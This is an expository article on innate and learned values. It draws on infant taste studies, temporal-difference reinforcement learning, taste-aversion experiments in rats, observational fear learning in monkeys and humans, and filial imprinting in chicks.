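# Innate and Learned Values in Animals and Artificial Agents

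## The terms reward, value and attention

Animals are born with some preferences and learn others. A newborn baby likes a sweet taste, which is an innate value. A child comes to like the rustle of a sweet wrapper only after hearing it a few times just before something sweet arrives, so that liking is a learned value. Together, innate and learned values determine much of what the child looks for, listens to and learns about next. Similarly, a robot or a game-playing program starts with what its designer built in and learns the rest from experience. Psychologists, biologists and computer scientists all study this division, and they share a vocabulary in which "reward", "value" and "innate" have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech.

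There is fairly good evidence that babies like sugar without having to learn to. Ventura and Mennella review some of it in *Innate and learned preferences for sweet taste during childhood*. Premature infants born as early as the 33rd week of gestation suck faster and harder on a sweet-flavoured nipple than on a plain one. When newborns taste something sweet, their hearts speed up and their faces relax, often into something like a smile. They also drink more of a sweeter solution. In *Neonatal facial expressions in response to different qualities and intensities of gustatory stimuli*, researchers filmed 23 newborns tasting water, sugar, urea and bitter quinine, and scored their faces double-blind. Some facial features appeared with every liquid, including water, so a single grimace is weak evidence of a reaction to a particular taste. Others consistently accompanied one taste and appeared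 more often when the solution was stronger.

"Innate" here means that the individual did not acquire the preference by learning about its object. This working definition is close to the view of the philosopher Richard Samuels that an innate trait is above all an unlearned one. Scholars dispute the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), Matteo Mameli and Patrick Bateson counted 26 candidate definitions, and some critics would drop the term from science.

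Under the working definition, a trait present at birth is not necessarily innate. Flavours from the mother's diet reach the fetus through the amniotic fluid, and children later prefer flavours they met that way, so a newborn can already have learned tastes. An innate preference can also change with age. Ventura and Mennella describe a study of 930 people in which the children's favourite sugar solution was nearly twice as concentrated as a typical cola and stronger than the one adults chose. The preferred strength drops during adolescence. Finally, a trait can be unlearned without being innate in any useful sense. *Innateness*, an article on the concept, gives the example of cuts and scratches, which people acquire but do not learn.

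### Fitness, reward and learned value

Fitness is reproductive success or, in a computer simulation, the score that the experimenter or an automatic search uses to select agents. Animals cannot measure their own fitness, so they learn from reward, a signal that is not itself learned during the animal's lifetime. Many writers call it "primary reward" to stress that it is not learned.

A sweet taste can be rewarding without improving an animal's fitness. In nature, sweet foods generally provided energy, so animals that sought them out ate better. But the sweet receptors in the gut and pancreas respond alike to sugar and to an equally sweet calorie-free sweetener, and Ventura and Mennella report that aspartame calms a baby in pain much as sugar does. Sugar delivered straight to the stomach does not calm the baby. Calming is not quite the same as reward, but we would expect this pattern if natural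 selection had attached the pleasure to the taste as a stand-in for the energy.

Learned value is the worth an agent assigns to a cue, a situation or an action because of what has followed it. Psychologists use the term secondary (or conditioned) reward for a cue, such as the wrapper, that has become rewarding by predicting a primary reward. Learning can also change how much a child likes something they liked from the start. Babies whose parents routinely gave them sweetened water in their first months liked it more than other babies did. But Ventura and Mennella find no compelling evidence that such exposure raises the liking for sweetness in general. Children instead learn which foods and drinks ought to taste sweet.

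These terms have exact counterparts in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function is the rule that turns the agent's situation into an amount of reward. A value function is the agent's learned estimate of the reward that will follow from each situation. The two can differ sharply at the same moment. Standing in the queue for an ice-cream van, for example, yields no reward but has a high value. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, match the reward function to the primary rewards that evolution wired into animals, and the value function to secondary reward. They judge reward functions by the fitness they bring, and suggest that good built-in rewards reflect what stays the same across environments, while learned values reflect what is peculiar to one. For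 example, a child might be born liking sweetness but have to learn which wrappers in the local shop contain sweets.

### How a cue gains value

The wrapper gets its value by classical conditioning, in which a learner encounters a neutral cue together with something that already matters to it, and the cue begins to produce a response by itself. The sweet arrives whatever the child does. In learning from consequences, called operant or instrumental conditioning, the outcome depends on the learner's action. For example, a child who finds a sweet in one drawer opens that drawer first next time. The two kinds of learning occur together in everyday life. Reinforcement learning connects them through the value function, since an agent that has learned which situations are worth being in can choose the actions that lead there.

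Sutton and Barto (1987), in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, proposed a mathematical account of how a cue gains value. The core of the method, as the chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* in their textbook gives it, is one line:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the present situation, V(s) is the agent's current estimate of that situation's value, s′ is the next situation, and r is the reward that arrives on the way there. The discount γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The step size α (alpha) is a number above 0 and up to 1 that sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The arrow means "becomes". The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next situation, minus the value the agent had expected. V(s) rises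 when things go better than expected (a positive error) and falls when they go worse.

In this example, one unit of reward always follows a rustle, and then the trial ends. The end state has a value of zero by convention, so γ has no effect yet. α is 0.5, and the rustle's value starts at zero.

| Trial | Value of the rustle before | Prediction error | Value of the rustle after |
|---|---|---|---|
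| 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 + 0 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.875 |

Each trial closes half of the remaining gap, so the value reaches about 0.999 after ten trials. If the wrapper is empty on the fourth trial, the error is 0 + 0 − 0.875, and the value of the rustle halves to 0.4375. With α at 0.1, the value would have reached only 0.271 after three trials.

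A cue that has gained value can give value to an earlier cue. Suppose instead that the sweets keep coming, and that from the fourth trial the child hears a cupboard door creak just before the rustle. No sweet arrives between the creak and the rustle, so r is zero for that step, but the rustle is already worth 0.875. With γ at 1, the creak's value rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.875, or 0.4375, in a single trial. Over many trials it climbs towards 1, as the rustle's does. With γ at 0.9 it would climb towards 0.9, and the value of a still earlier cue towards 0.81, so cues further from the reward end up with lower values.

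Secondary reward lasts only as long as primary reward eventually follows it, or until the learner finds out that it no longer does. If the sweets stop on the trial when the creak first appears, the creak still gains a value of 0.4375, while the rustle's value falls to the same figure. On the next trial the creak's value stays the same and the rustle's halves again. On the third, the creak's value starts to fall too, to about 0.33, and both values then decline towards zero.

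Using one estimate to correct another also lets the agent learn before the outcome is known. *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the example of a driver who leaves the office expecting to be home in 30 minutes. Twenty-five minutes later, the driver is stuck in a traffic jam and expects to need another 25. The driver can raise the first estimate from 30 minutes towards 50 before getting home.

The simple update does not explain everything that animals do. *Higher-Order Conditioning* (2021) reviews experiments in which cues affect behaviour indirectly. In some of them, an animal meets two neutral cues together, and one later comes to predict something important. The animal's behaviour towards the other cue can then change too. If the child had heard the creak and rustle together before either meant anything, and had then heard the rustle alone before sweets, the creak should still be worth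 zero by the equation, because its value changes only when the child hears it again. An animal that responds to the creak anyway must have kept some record of which cues occurred together.

Recordings from monkeys nonetheless give the equation some biological support. Once a monkey has learned that a tone precedes a squirt of juice, the neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine respond to the tone and not to the juice. The equation's prediction errors shift in the same way. By the tenth trial in the table, the sweet would produce an error of only 0.002, while the rustle, if nothing predicts it, would produce an error of nearly 1. *A neural substrate of prediction and reward* (1997) says the output of these neurons "apparently" signals errors in predicting rewarding events. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, states more firmly that dopamine neurons emit a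 prediction error signal and send it widely, to the frontal cortex and to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain.

### Where the reward signal arises

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning has two boxes, the agent and the environment. The agent sends actions to the environment, which sends back a new situation and a reward. Because a "critic" inside the environment box computes the reward, the reward appears to come from the outside world.

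Singh and colleagues call this "seriously misleading" for anyone who wants to apply the framework to animals. Their redrawn diagram has a large box for the organism, with two smaller boxes inside. The agent, in a narrow sense, is only the part that learns and decides. It is surrounded by an internal environment, which consists of the other systems in the animal's body and brain and includes the critic. Sensations from the outside world reach this internal environment, where the critic produces a reward and passes it to the agent. The internal environment then turns the agent's decisions into movements.

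On this view, a sweet is an object that contains no reward. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, distinguish such objects from the reward signals they may trigger. The signal depends on both the food and how full the animal is, so a third slice of cake produces a weaker signal than the first. For an artificial agent, points on a video game screen are just pixels until a designer writes a rule that turns them into reward. A part that rates how good the agent's present situation is, and so directs its learning, is also called an evaluator.

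If every reward signal arises inside the organism, the difference between curiosity and hunger cannot be that one has an internal reward and the other an external one. Barto and colleagues treat exploration and play as primary rewards, built in because they helped earlier generations to reproduce, even though they meet no immediate need of the body. They reject the idea that exploring is a secondary reward, pleasant because it has led to food in the past. Children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to connect exploring with food or anything else they need. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a curiosity reward for machines, which an agent receives when its predictions improve. An agent rewarded simply for correct predictions could collect reward forever by staring at a blank wall.

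### Two ways in which value steers attention

Attention is the preferential processing of some features of the environment over others. Value can direct attention to features the agent has not yet learned about. In 1908 the psychologist William McDougall included this in his definition of instinct as an inherited disposition to perceive and "pay attention to" objects of a certain class, to feel a particular excitement on perceiving them, and to act on it. In the update, such an innate bias affects s, the situation as the agent registers it. If the child never notices a creak, the creak is not part of s and cannot gain value, however much sugar follows it. What an animal is born with can therefore shape its learning through both the rewards it feels and the cues it notices.

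Value can also change what an agent notices after it has learned. *The ontogeny of face recognition* (2001) describes an experiment in which 140 infants aged nine or twelve weeks, some calm and some crying, sat facing a researcher for three and a half minutes. She either smiled and looked into the infant's eyes or looked above its forehead. Meanwhile, she gave some infants a 12% sugar solution, by syringe or on a pacifier, and gave others nothing. The mother then held her infant over her shoulder so that it faced the researcher and a stranger, and the team recorded where it looked. Calm infants came to prefer the researcher's face if they had received both sugar and eye contact. Sugar without eye contact did not produce this preference, so the value of the taste had not simply spread to whatever face was in front of them.

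## Rats and monkeys that learn some dangers more readily than others

The temporal-difference equation uses the same step size, α, for every cue and outcome. A rustle, a smell and a flash of light would all gain value at the same rate from the same sweet, provided the child noticed them. Many psychologists once made a similar assumption about animals, called equipotentiality, which holds that an animal can link any cue with any outcome equally well. A Macmillan textbook quotes Gregory Kimble, who wrote in 1956 that responses "can be conditioned to any stimulus that the organism can perceive".

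The psychologist John Garcia was studying low doses of radiation, which had little visible effect on rats except that they drank less in the radiation chamber than in their home cages. Domjan (2015) explains in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that the chamber had plastic water bottles and the home cages had glass ones, so Garcia suspected that the rats were avoiding a slight difference in taste. When he and his colleagues flavoured the chamber's water with saccharin, the rats drank far less of it.

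### Bright, noisy, flavoured water

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, tested whether rats learn to associate illness with other cues as readily as with taste. When the rats licked a spout, they received flavoured water and set off a light and a noise at the same time. Lithium or X-rays then made some rats ill, while others received electric shocks. After several rounds, the researchers tested the taste separately from the light and noise.

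| Cue tested alone | Rats that had been ill | Rats that had been shocked |
|---|---|---|
| Flavoured water, no light or noise | Strong avoidance | Little or none |
| Plain water with light and noise | Little or none | Strong avoidance |

Equipotentiality is compatible with some cues being more noticeable than others, and some outcomes being worse than others, but not with this crossed pattern. Suppose that the speed of learning is the salience of the cue (how much it stands out) multiplied by the strength of the outcome. If the taste has a salience of 0.6 and the light and noise 0.3, and illness has a strength of 0.5 and shock a strength of 1, then the speed of learning with illness is 0.3 for the taste and 0.15 for the light and noise. With shock, the speeds are 0.6 and 0.3. Whatever positive numbers one picks, the cue that is learned faster with illness is also learned faster with shock.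 In Garcia and Koelling's rats, the cue that was learned faster changed with the outcome, so α would have to depend on the particular pair of cue and outcome. Psychologists call this a selective association, a tendency to learn some pairings of cue and outcome more readily than others.

Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the paper reporting this result. Some reviewers, he recalls, complained of too many treatments and others of too few. He and his colleagues then repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shocked rats avoided pellets based on size and ignored taste, and sick rats did the opposite.

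The bias is a matter of degree. Domjan notes that other researchers have taught rats to avoid a taste by following it with shock, though under very different conditions. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Why does your tummy hurt*, pairings such as taste with shock, or bright light with nausea, took repeated exposure to learn, and the learning did not last as well.

### Learning across hours

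In most learning experiments, animals fail to connect a cue with an outcome that comes more than a few seconds later, but rats can learn to avoid a taste when illness begins several hours afterwards, sometimes from a single experience. In a thesis reviewing this work, Ouellette (1976) cites experiments in which the aversion weakened as the gap between drinking and poisoning grew from half an hour to 24 hours. Domjan says nobody has found learning over delays of four to six hours in other situations.

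Such delays are hard to explain with the simple equation, in which value usually reaches an early cue by passing back through the events in between. A rat that drinks at noon and falls ill at four has seen and heard many things since. The psychologist Sam Revusky proposed that the rat still associates the illness with the taste because these other events hardly compete. If rats don't readily associate sights and sounds with illness, a taste from hours ago may still be the cue they link to it most easily. On this theory, selective association makes long-delay learning possible.

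Martin Seligman, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, put findings like these into a general scheme in 1970. According to Seligman's (1980) later note on that paper, evolution has prepared organisms to associate certain events, left them unprepared to associate others, and "contraprepared" them to associate still others. Simply Psychology's *Biological Preparedness* describes a continuum based on how much training an animal needs. A prepared association may take one trial, whereas an unprepared one takes repeated pairings. Seligman also suggested that the laws of learning and their underlying mechanisms might differ along the continuum.

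Preparedness, measured this way, describes how fast an animal learns, so using it to explain that speed would be circular. Showing that evolution produced the bias requires separate evidence that the animal did not learn it from its own experience.

### Ruling out sensitisation and early experience

Garcia and Koelling's experiment had no control groups, as Domjan points out, so it could not show that the rats had linked the cues with shock or illness. Shock might make a rat nervous of lights and noises for a while, and illness might make it wary of tastes, whichever cue had come before.

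Domjan and his student Van Miller found that such sensitisation does occur, but only briefly. Rats avoided an unfamiliar light or noise if they were shocked immediately before the test, but not if they were shocked five minutes before it. Rats injected with lithium avoided saccharin 35 minutes after the injection, but not six hours after it.

Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment in which sensitisation could not produce the result. On the first day, rats licked a spout that gave either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, and then received either lithium, which made them ill, or a shock. The next day, each of these rats received the other treatment, with no cue. Every conditioned rat had therefore suffered both illness and shock, and the groups differed only in which one had followed the cue. Two further groups received harmless salt-water injections. After three days to get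 used to the apparatus again, the rats could choose between plain water and the spout that produced their cue. Rats almost completely avoided the light if shock had followed it, and the saccharin if illness had followed it. Rats given the other two pairings showed no sign of learning.

In later work, Miller measured responses other than drinking. Shocked rats froze when they heard a noise that had preceded the shock. Rats that had been ill responded to saccharin in their mouths by gaping, wiping their chins and shaking their heads. The selectivity thus did not depend on measuring drinking.

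An adult rat, however, has had a long time to learn which events go together. Every meal gives it a taste followed by a feeling in the gut, while sights and sounds are more often followed by events outside its body. In 1974 the psychologist Thomas Testa argued that rats could have learned the bias from such experience before they reached the laboratory.

Domjan's group answered this with newborn rats. The eyes and ears of five-day-old pups are still closed, so the researchers replaced the light and noise with the feel of smooth cardboard. For the taste, they ran saccharin solution into the pups' mouths. Some groups received lithium, which made them ill, and others received a shock. The team later measured how much saccharin the pups swallowed, and how long they stayed on cardboard when the other side of the chamber was covered in terry cloth. The pups that had been ill avoided only the saccharin,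 and the shocked pups avoided only the cardboard. George Gemberling and Domjan found the same pattern in one-day-old pups in 1982.

A one-day-old rat has had very little time to learn what usually follows eating. It could have learned before birth, as fetuses learn the flavours of their mother's diet, but only if some experience in the womb taught it to connect tastes with illness and textures with pain. Domjan thinks a strong genetic basis is more plausible, and on this evidence he is probably right. The main weakness is that few studies have tested this fully. Among about three thousand published reports on taste aversion, he counts fewer than a dozen that used the full crossed design, and five of those came from his own group.

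The results from the day-old pups also count against Revusky's theory. The pups learned to avoid saccharin only when the lithium injection came immediately, and failed with delays of 30 or 90 minutes. They associated selectively but could not learn across long gaps, so selective association cannot be enough to produce long-delay learning.

### Similarity between cue and outcome

A bias present on the first day of life could be more general than a rule about food and poison. A taste lingers and illness builds gradually, while a light, a click and a shock all start and stop abruptly. An animal born with a tendency to link events that unfold at a similar pace would therefore show Garcia and Koelling's result.

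Bowman (1976) tested this idea by inflating a balloon in rats' stomachs, which causes discomfort that starts and ends much faster than poisoning does. The rats still learned to avoid the flavour that came before it, which suggests that slow onset is not essential. The length of the discomfort seemed to matter. In one experiment of this type, ten minutes of inflation produced a stronger aversion than four, and half a minute produced none. Half a minute of inflation may have been too mild, or rats may be poor at linking tastes with very brief events.

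The newborn pups linked a cardboard floor, which is a lasting cue, with a brief shock, which is further evidence that similar timing is not the whole explanation. This result is not evidence against similarity of place, because a texture and a shock both act on the skin, while a taste and an illness both follow from something entering the body. If similarity of place is the true basis of the bias, part of the bias is still innate, but that part is broader than a rule about poison.

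### Monkeys that learn fear from a film

Similarity of timing or place would not lead a monkey to connect another monkey's fear with a snake more readily than with a flower. Rhesus monkeys raised in the wild usually fear snakes, but most raised in a laboratory do not. In earlier experiments, laboratory-reared monkeys became intensely afraid of snakes after watching a wild-reared monkey panic near one. Mineka and Cook found significant fear after one such session.

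To compare snakes with flowers, experimenters had to show observer monkeys equal fear directed at each. This is difficult with live animals, because a monkey that panics at a snake will not panic at a flower, and observers learn more from a more frightened model. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, solved this problem by filming two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy snake. They then edited the film to replace the original snake with either a toy snake or a pair of silk flowers, so that the frightened behaviour was identical in both versions.

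The observers in the first experiment were 22 laboratory-reared monkeys, aged 4 to 11 years, that had never encountered snakes or flowers. One group watched the snake version and the other the flower version. Each film had six one-minute scenes of a monkey showing fear and 14 short scenes of the same monkey calmly reaching over a wooden block for food. The observers watched two films per session for 12 sessions over three to four weeks, for a total of 144 minutes of fear scenes each.

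Before and after the films, the researchers tested each observer with the real objects. They placed a toy snake, a flower or a block in an open box, with food on the far side, and timed how long the monkey took to reach over it. A monkey that did not reach within a minute scored 60 seconds. They also counted 12 signs of disturbance, including grimacing, clutching the cage and retreating to the back wall.

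Before the films, both groups reached quickly over every object and showed little disturbance. The snake group was no slower with toy snakes than with wooden blocks, which is good evidence that these monkeys did not already fear toy snakes. After the films, the snake group took significantly longer to reach over the toy snakes and showed more disturbance near them. The flower group's behaviour towards flowers did not change.

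In the second experiment, 20 other laboratory-reared monkeys watched films with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. One group saw a monkey panic at the crocodile and stay calm with the rabbit, and the other saw the reverse. Only the group that had seen panic at the crocodile came to fear it, and neither group came to fear the rabbit. If the sight of fear made observers wary of anything reptilian, both groups should have come to fear the crocodile. Monkeys that had seen panic at the rabbit were less disturbed by it afterwards. The increase in disturbance at the crocodile narrowly missed significance (p = 0.0126, against a threshold of 0.0125), but the delay in reaching over the crocodile was clearly significant.

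Salience is unlikely to explain why monkeys learned to fear toy snakes more readily than silk flowers. The snakes were dull brown or green and did not move, while the flowers were brightly coloured. In a related experiment, Cook and Mineka used filmed snakes and flowers as signals for food, and monkeys learned about both at fairly similar rates. Flowers were therefore good cues for food, though poor ones for fear. This falls short of the full crossed pattern in rats, because flowers were not a better signal for food than snakes.

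### An inherited readiness to learn

In the tests before the films, the monkeys reached over a toy snake for food as readily as over a block, so they had no innate aversion to snakes. Their later fear was a learned negative value, but the readiness to acquire it when another monkey panics appears to be innate. In terms of the equation, an animal can inherit a larger α for some pairs of cue and outcome than for others, in addition to the rewards it feels and the cues it registers. With this arrangement, a monkey that grows up where nobody fears snakes need not waste time avoiding them, while one that sees a companion panic can learn to fear them without being bitten.

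Cook and Mineka call it "highly likely" that the difference comes from the evolutionary history of the species rather than the individual monkeys' lives. Their evidence is weaker than the evidence from newborn rats, because the observer monkeys had lived in a laboratory for years and might have learned something relevant there. The link to ancestral danger is also partly guesswork. Rhesus monkeys evolved in India alongside cobras and other poisonous snakes, but Cook and Mineka found few data showing that snakes preyed on them, and even fewer for crocodiles. They suggested testing primates that evolved without dangerous snakes, and testing monkeys with reptiles that never threatened them, such as turtles. If monkeys learned to fear turtles as readily as snakes, the bias would be towards reptiles in general.

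It is also unclear how a monkey that has never seen a snake recognises one. It could inherit something like a stored picture, or it could respond to features that dangerous animals share. People tend to be more afraid of animals that they find ugly, slimy, fast or sudden in their movements. Cook and Mineka's rubber toys were neither slimy nor fast, and the monkeys had no experience of the real animals that could have led them to expect those qualities. This suggests that such features are not necessary, but it does not show that monkeys inherit a complete picture of a snake. They could have responded to a simpler visual feature of the toy snakes, such as a long curved shape.

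### Fear conditioning in people

Since the 1970s, Arne Ohman and others have looked for the same bias in people. In a typical experiment, researchers show volunteers pictures of snakes, spiders, flowers and mushrooms, and follow some pictures with a mild electric shock. They measure skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. They often then show the pictures without shocks and track how long the response takes to fade (extinction).

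Stussi, Brosch and Sander (2015) regard slow extinction as the critical evidence for preparedness. In the studies they cite, learned responses to snakes and angry faces persisted, while those to flowers and happy faces faded quickly. *Venomous snakes elicit stronger fear than nonvenomous ones* (2020) describes an experiment that compared responses to pictures paired with shocks and pictures shown without them. The difference was larger for snakes and spiders than for flowers and mushrooms, even in people with no particular fear of those animals. The review *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* (2019) concludes that threatening pictures appear to produce faster learning and slower extinction.

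The evidence is less consistent than these summaries suggest. *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* (2022) describes the support for preparedness in earlier research as "varying", and Cook and Mineka had already noted failures to replicate the slow extinction. Some critics also objected that people often learn about both kinds of picture equally fast. Cook and Mineka replied that volunteers learn so rapidly in these experiments that a difference in speed could not show up. This reply is reasonable, but it means that the human results support slower extinction more than the readier learning seen in monkeys.

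The human experiments have two deeper problems. First, a small rise in sweating may reflect attention more than fear, and researchers cannot ethically give volunteers a phobia to find out. Second, every adult volunteer has heard stories about snakes, so a persistent response could come from a dislike learned from culture. Some experiments found that snake pictures had an advantage when followed by a shock but not when followed by other outcomes. This makes it less likely that the pictures are just more striking, but it does not show where the association came from.

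In *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, Ohman and Mineka (2001) used the human and animal findings to propose an evolved "fear module". They argued that, in threatening circumstances, cues that signalled danger to our ancestors activate this module preferentially and automatically, with little influence from conscious thought. They placed its core in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. The results of the monkey film experiments fit the claim about ancestral cues, but they cannot show that a dedicated circuit exists, because a more general learning system with a few built-in biases could produce the same behaviour.

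*Understanding animal fears* offers a different explanation of why people fear some animals more than others. In that study, perceived unpredictability accounted for 98% of the variation in fear between animals, and perceived uncontrollability for 94%. Ratings of danger were also related to fear, although very few participants had ever had a bad experience with the animal they feared. But a person who is terrified of spiders may call them unpredictable because of that fear, which makes these percentages less decisive than they look. Perceived unpredictability also does not easily explain why a monkey that has never seen a real snake fears a motionless rubber one.

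People's fear of snakes is not fixed, whatever they inherit. *Fear inoculation among snake experts* (2021) compared questionnaire scores from snake experts, firefighters and college students, and found that people with more experience of snakes feared them less. Participants who had been bitten also scored lower on fear of snakes, the opposite of what we would expect if one painful encounter always left a lasting fear. The paper suggests that harmless exposure may protect people against a fear they are prepared to learn. But people who are relaxed around snakes are also more likely to take up work with them, and a questionnaire given once cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

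## Newly hatched chicks and what they choose to follow

Laboratory monkeys learn to fear snakes more readily than flowers, so they must already respond to some feature of an animal they have never seen. A newly hatched chick similarly needs to stay close to a hen it has never seen. It does so mainly through filial imprinting, in which a young bird learns the features of an object it sees soon after hatching, then stays near that object and avoids others. The object is usually the mother or a sibling in nature, but it can be a box in a laboratory.

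### Lorenz's account

Imprinting is associated with the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz, although *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* (2024) credits Douglas Spalding with first describing it. Lorenz showed that goslings hatched in an incubator attached themselves to the first moving thing they saw, which was his boots, according to *Attraction to Motion* (2005).

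Lorenz thought that only some birds imprint. Bolhuis (1991), in *Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting*, explains that greylag goslings would follow their human keeper, but newly hatched curlews would not. Lorenz concluded that a curlew has an innate "schema" of the right companion, whereas a goose forms its schema from experience.

He also thought that imprinting differed from ordinary learning because it needed no obvious reward, could not be reversed and happened only during a short period early in life. He was wrong about reversal. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes chicks that imprinted on a green or blue ball and then came to prefer the other colour after long exposure to it, though chicks tend to drift back to their first attachment later. There is an early sensitive period, but imprinting helps to end it, since a chick that is familiar with one object avoids new ones.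 Thyroid hormones also play a critical part, according to *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026).

Lorenz's claim about reward is harder to judge. A chick can imprint on a red box that never brings food or warmth, so it does not learn to value the box as a child learns to value a sweet wrapper. But the sight of the object seems to be rewarding in itself. Bolhuis describes chicks that learned to step on a pedal to bring a moving object into view, although they had never seen it before. Perhaps movement is the primary reward, and the object's colour and shape gain value by accompanying it. The temporal-difference equation might then apply to imprinting after all, but Bolhuis considers it unclear whether chicks learn in this way.

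### Measuring a chick's preference

In a typical experiment, researchers hatch chicks in the dark and show them a conspicuous object about 24 hours later. They return the chicks to the dark, then give them a choice between that object and another. The preference score is the percentage of a chick's approach activity that it directs at the familiar object, so 50 means no preference and 100 means the chick approached only that object.

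Chicks that spend 15 minutes with a rotating, illuminated red box or blue cylinder can form a preference for it that lasts at least two days. Finer distinctions take longer to learn. Chicks learned to tell apart two stuffed hens with similar plumage after four 50-minute sessions.

Learning can overcome a chick's initial preferences. In one experiment in McCabe's 2026 review, researchers gave dark-reared chicks a choice between the box and the cylinder, then trained each chick with the object it had approached less. The mean score for that object rose from 39.8 to 73.0. The memory also takes time to stabilize. In another experiment, chicks that could rest for six hours, starting five hours after training began, had a mean final score of 84.8. Chicks whose sleep the researchers disturbed during those hours averaged 56.2, even though they rested for six hours afterwards.

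Untrained chicks have some simple preferences. For example, they slightly prefer a red flashing light to a yellow one, and chicks trained with the red light end up preferring it more strongly than chicks trained with the yellow light prefer theirs. Bolhuis also reports that researchers bred quail over several generations for different colour preferences in untrained chicks. This is good evidence that genetic differences can affect what a young bird approaches.

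### Stuffed hens and red boxes

The biologists Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and Johan Bolhuis found a more complex preference in the 1980s. With colleagues, they kept chicks in the dark and, about 24 hours after hatching, put them in running wheels for two one-hour periods, still in darkness. They then let each chick choose between a rotating red box and a rotating stuffed jungle fowl, a bird that resembles the presumed ancestor of domestic chickens. Chicks tested two hours after the wheel showed no significant preference, but those tested 24 hours after it, at about 50 hours old, preferred the stuffed fowl.

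Neither group had seen a hen or a box before the test, so the preference developed without any experience of its object. It still required some kind of experience, since chicks that the researchers left undisturbed in the dark did not show it.

The team then tested how this preference combines with learning. They exposed some chicks to the hen, some to the box and others only to white light. In every group, the preference for the hen was stronger 24 hours after training than two hours after. Training also affected the chicks' preferences, and the gap between trained and untrained chicks was about the same at both times.

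To use invented numbers, suppose untrained chicks direct 50% of their approach at the hen in the early test and 65% in the late one. If training with the box lowers each figure by 25 points, box-trained chicks go from 25% to 40%. They still prefer the box in the late test, but less strongly, even though they have seen nothing new between the tests.

Forgetting the box cannot explain the change in these chicks. In *Predispositions and learning*, Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn (1992) gave box-trained chicks a choice between the red box and an unfamiliar striped blue one. If the chicks were forgetting the red box, their preference for it should have weakened, but it did not change over time. The preference for the box over the hen also stayed constant in chicks that began training after the sensitive period for developing the attraction to hens.

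To find out which part of the hen mattered, Johnson and Horn gave chicks a choice between an intact stuffed fowl and a damaged one. Some of the damaged fowl had their wings, head, rump and legs reassembled in the wrong places. In the most extreme version, small pieces of the skin covered a rotating box. Chicks preferred the intact bird only when the alternative had no recognisable fowl features. They liked a head and neck alone as much as a whole hen. They also liked a stuffed duck, and even a stuffed polecat, as much as a hen, so the preference is not specific to their own species.

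Horn, Johnson and Bolhuis concluded that chicks rely on two separate processes. An unlearned preference, which they call a predisposition, directs the chick's attention towards things with a head and neck. A learning process then stores the features of the object the chick has been near. The nearest thing with a head and neck will usually be the mother hen, so a rough preference is enough to start the chick learning about her.

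This predisposition differs from the selective associations in rats, which make some pairings easier to learn. It is not clear that chicks learn faster about hens than about boxes. Bolhuis cites experiments in which chicks needed more exposure to a stuffed fowl than to an artificial object to reach a similar score. But *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* (2021) describes stronger preferences in chicks that imprinted on something they already tended to approach. The predisposition also does not prevent chicks from learning about other things, since chicks that had already developed it could still imprint on a red box.

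### Separating the two processes in the brain

Brain lesion experiments first suggested that there were two processes. A region of the chick's forebrain called the IMM (IMHV in older papers) appears to store memories of the imprinting object. Horn and McCabe reviewed several experiments in which researchers had destroyed this region. The damage eliminated learned preferences for coloured boxes and cylinders, but only partly reduced preferences for a stuffed fowl. Later work explained the difference by showing that chicks with the region destroyed on both sides of the brain failed to imprint, but still developed the predisposition towards hens.

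Chicks with these lesions could still learn a task in which their reward was the sight of an imprinting object, so the damage had not simply made them less able to see or less interested in moving objects. They apparently found the object rewarding to look at but could not learn to recognise it.

Drugs and hormones also affect the two processes differently. The nerve poison DSP4 impairs imprinting at a dose that leaves the predisposition intact. Testosterone raised the preference scores of chicks trained with a stuffed fowl, but not of those trained with a red box, so it may act on the predisposition and not on learning. Together with the lesion results, these findings are stronger evidence for two processes than the lesion results alone, because damage to a single process might affect a weak preference more than a strong one.

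In *A Neural Network Model of Naive Preference and Filial Imprinting*, Hadden built a small neural network that received crude 6-by-6-pixel pictures. One set of connections was fixed and favoured a picture of a head and neck, while another set changed with experience. Averaged over ten networks, training shifted preferences in the same direction as in chicks. However, the predisposition appeared quickly in the model and then weakened, whereas in chicks it grows over several hours. The model shows that a fixed preference and a learned one can share control of approach, but it does not explain how the chick's preference develops.

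### Faces and walking dots

Researchers later found that the natural arrangement of the eyes and mouth attracts chicks to the head. Chicks also respond to the way animals move. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (2005), Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato hatched and raised chicks in darkness, then showed them animations made only of points of light. The points followed the torso and limbs of a walking animal, so the chicks could see its movement but not its outline.

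*Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* (2022) reports that the chicks preferred a walking hen to two alternatives. In one, a single frame of the hen moved up and down the screen as a rigid block. In the other, the points moved in arbitrary directions. Motion alone therefore does not explain the preference. The preference extended to the movements of other vertebrates, including a cat, a potential predator. Vallortigara and colleagues suggest that chicks are drawn to things that move semi-rigidly, as animals with skeletons do, and then learn the details by imprinting.

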